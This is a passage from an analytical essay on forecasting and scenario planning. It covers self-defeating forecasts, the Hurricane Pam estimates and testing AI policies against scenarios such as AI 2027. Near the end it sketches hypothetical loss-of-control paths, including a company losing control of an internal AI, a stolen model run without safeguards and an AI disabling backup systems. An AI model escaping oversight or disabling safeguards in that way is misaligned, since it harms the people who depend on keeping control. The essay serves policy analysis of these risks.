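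Planning for the wrong virus explains only part of the failure. Hallett concludes that Britain was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. Hospitals and social care were running close to or beyond capacity, many people were already in poor health, and the institutions responsible for planning were too complicated. An influenza pandemic would have exposed the same weaknesses. Planners who had added a coronavirus to their scenarios without freeing up hospital capacity would still have been in serious trouble.

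### When a warning closes the path

A scenario can also get the mechanism wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a writer warns that a harm will come by path A, officials close path A, and the harm then comes by another path. In the record, this looks the same as any other wrong mechanism.

The earlier example shows how often this could happen. Without a warning, the harm has a 45% chance of coming by path A and a 5% chance of coming by another path, so A's share is 0.9. Officials heed the warning and stop nine out of ten cases on path A, which cuts its chance to 4.5%. If the harm still happens, the chance that it came by another path is 5 / 9.5, or 53%. The writer will then more likely than not seem to have had the wrong mechanism, even though the writer judged the paths correctly and the warning cut the total risk from 50% to 9.5%.

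*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasts that affect what they predict. It defines a forecast F as correct if F equals the probability of the outcome once F has been announced, or F = P(outcome | do(F)). Sometimes no forecast can be correct. In one of the paper's examples, officials order social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of a wave of Covid-19 above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. No forecast is correct here, because announcing one above 50% makes the chance of a wave 0%, and announcing any other makes it 100%.

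The solution is to forecast what will happen under each possible response. "A wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it" is correct whatever the officials decide. This works as long as the forecast influences the outcome only through the response it names. For a scenario, the writer would say how likely each path is if nobody acts, and how likely each is if officials close path A. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British government published in June 2026 to test its policies, does part of this. Its five stories leave out any policy response by the British government, so a grader should treat them as forecasts of what happens without one.

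Pam's estimate of 61,290 deaths was a forecast of this kind, because it assumed that only 36% of 1.9 million people would leave. Beriwal thinks the frightening estimate was one reason officials pushed so hard for evacuation in 2005, though she gives most of the credit to the National Weather Service and the media. If she is right, the estimate was wrong partly because it led more people to leave.

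The Pam estimate implies that about 5% of the 1.2 million people who stayed would die. If 85% had left instead, 285,000 would have stayed, and the same death rate would give about 14,000 deaths. The real number would have been about 5,000 even if everyone missing in January 2006 had died. By this rough calculation, the larger evacuation accounts for most of the gap but not all of it. Katrina also passed east of the city, whereas Pam hit it directly, and the assumed death rate may have been too high.

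Forecasts for each response create a new problem, because nobody can check the forecast for a response that officials didn't choose. Boeken and colleagues give an example that amounts to a manager choosing between two projects, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the manager picks the better project, and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better project has only a 20% chance, the manager picks the other one and the false forecast is never tested. That project's result is easier to predict, so the forecaster lowers the expected penalty to about 0.19 by giving bad advice.

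Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general. Their remedies include rewarding forecasters according to how well the decision turns out and comparing forecasts with results from repeated cases, which requires at least two observations of each response people choose. Neither suits a scenario about the whole future of AI, because that future happens only once and the officials who act on the scenario don't pay its author.

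A grader who can't rely on a formula has to look for evidence that the path was open. If officials closed path A, the grader has to check whether anyone tried to use it and whether the barrier stopped them. Without such evidence, "you prevented it" is as hard to refute as the excuses Tetlock's experts made. Kokotajlo couldn't use this defense for Diplomacy, because nobody stopped the labs from training on games, and Meta did it.

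Closing path A can also shift the harm to another path, which is likely when the outcome is robust or a determined opponent is behind it. In the example, blocking A stops 40.5 percentage points of risk. If more than about 38% of the blocked cases then happen by another path, limiting the consequences is the better choice, even though A's original share was 0.9. Although robustness is a good excuse for an author who named the wrong path, it also means that naming the right one may not be enough for an official who has to prevent the outcome.

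### AI policies under a different mechanism

In October 2025, Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a test for AI policies in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible, concrete scenario in which it makes the world better. Being unable to write one is a "big red flag", but the test is only a minimum standard, and a policy that passes may still be a bad idea.

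The two argue that writing out the steps exposes weaknesses that an abstract argument can hide. A policy may be little more than an appealing phrase, such as "democratic" development of AI. It may depend on a bad analogy, as when someone recommends retraining workers for new jobs that AI could also do. Or it may assume that governments and companies will act against their own interests.

The test also changed their own plans. While writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, they realized that neither country would have a reliable way to check that the other was complying. So they added an urgent program, earlier in the story, to develop the technology for checking. Writing out a mechanism step by step is useful because it shows what has to be ready before a policy can work.

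Turner and Kokotajlo's main example of a policy that fails is liability, which makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses an AI called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold but isn't sure it can trust Agent-4. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, it may lose control of it, but if it stops, it loses its lead. The threat of a lawsuit barely affects that choice. But Turner and Kokotajlo accept that liability could work if the main danger is people misusing AI, since courts would still be there to make the company pay.

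The verdict on liability therefore depends on the mechanism in the test scenario. Testing against a single scenario will favor policies designed for that scenario's path, which in the decision example is like assuming a share of 1. Turner and Kokotajlo call anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of their method, and recommend policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) also warns that planning from a single scenario makes anchoring more likely. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* tests policies against five futures instead of one, from a collapse in AI progress to an intelligence explosion.

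Those five futures differ in their outcomes as well as their mechanisms. To find out how much a policy depends on the mechanism, a planner can vary it while keeping the outcome fixed. Suppose the outcome is that people lose control of a powerful AI. In *AI 2027*, this happens because two rivals race to automate AI research. It could also happen because a thief copies a model and runs it without safeguards, or because companies gradually hand over decisions that nobody can take back.

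| Policy | Kind of response | A path on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for developers | Prevention | A company loses control of an AI that it uses only internally |
| An American-Chinese pause, with checks | Prevention | A thief runs a stolen model in a third country |
| Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research | Early signs | Companies gradually hand over decisions to models that already exist |
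| Backups and manual controls for power stations and hospitals | Limiting the consequences | An AI disables the backups too |

Backups stay useful across the widest range of causes. They help against a stolen model, a reckless company or a criminal with no AI, and nobody has to decide which is most likely before installing them. The pause is useful in fewer cases, but slower development could also reduce the danger from stolen models if it left thieves with weaker ones to steal. Tracking research speed is a good way to test the story in *AI 2027*, but someone who relied on it alone could wrongly conclude that they were safe because research wasn't speeding up.

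Limiting the consequences isn't the best response to every danger. The decision example assumes that it averts half the harm, but it may avert very little if the harm is human extinction, as in one of *AI 2027*'s two endings. If it averts only 5 units instead of 50, its expected gain is 0.5 × 5 − 10 = −7.5, while blocking a path with a share of only 0.3 still gains 3.5. People who fear extinction therefore have good reason to argue about mechanisms, however uncertain those mechanisms are. Blocking three such paths, each with a share of 0.3, would gain 10.5, and planners would need a separate story for each.
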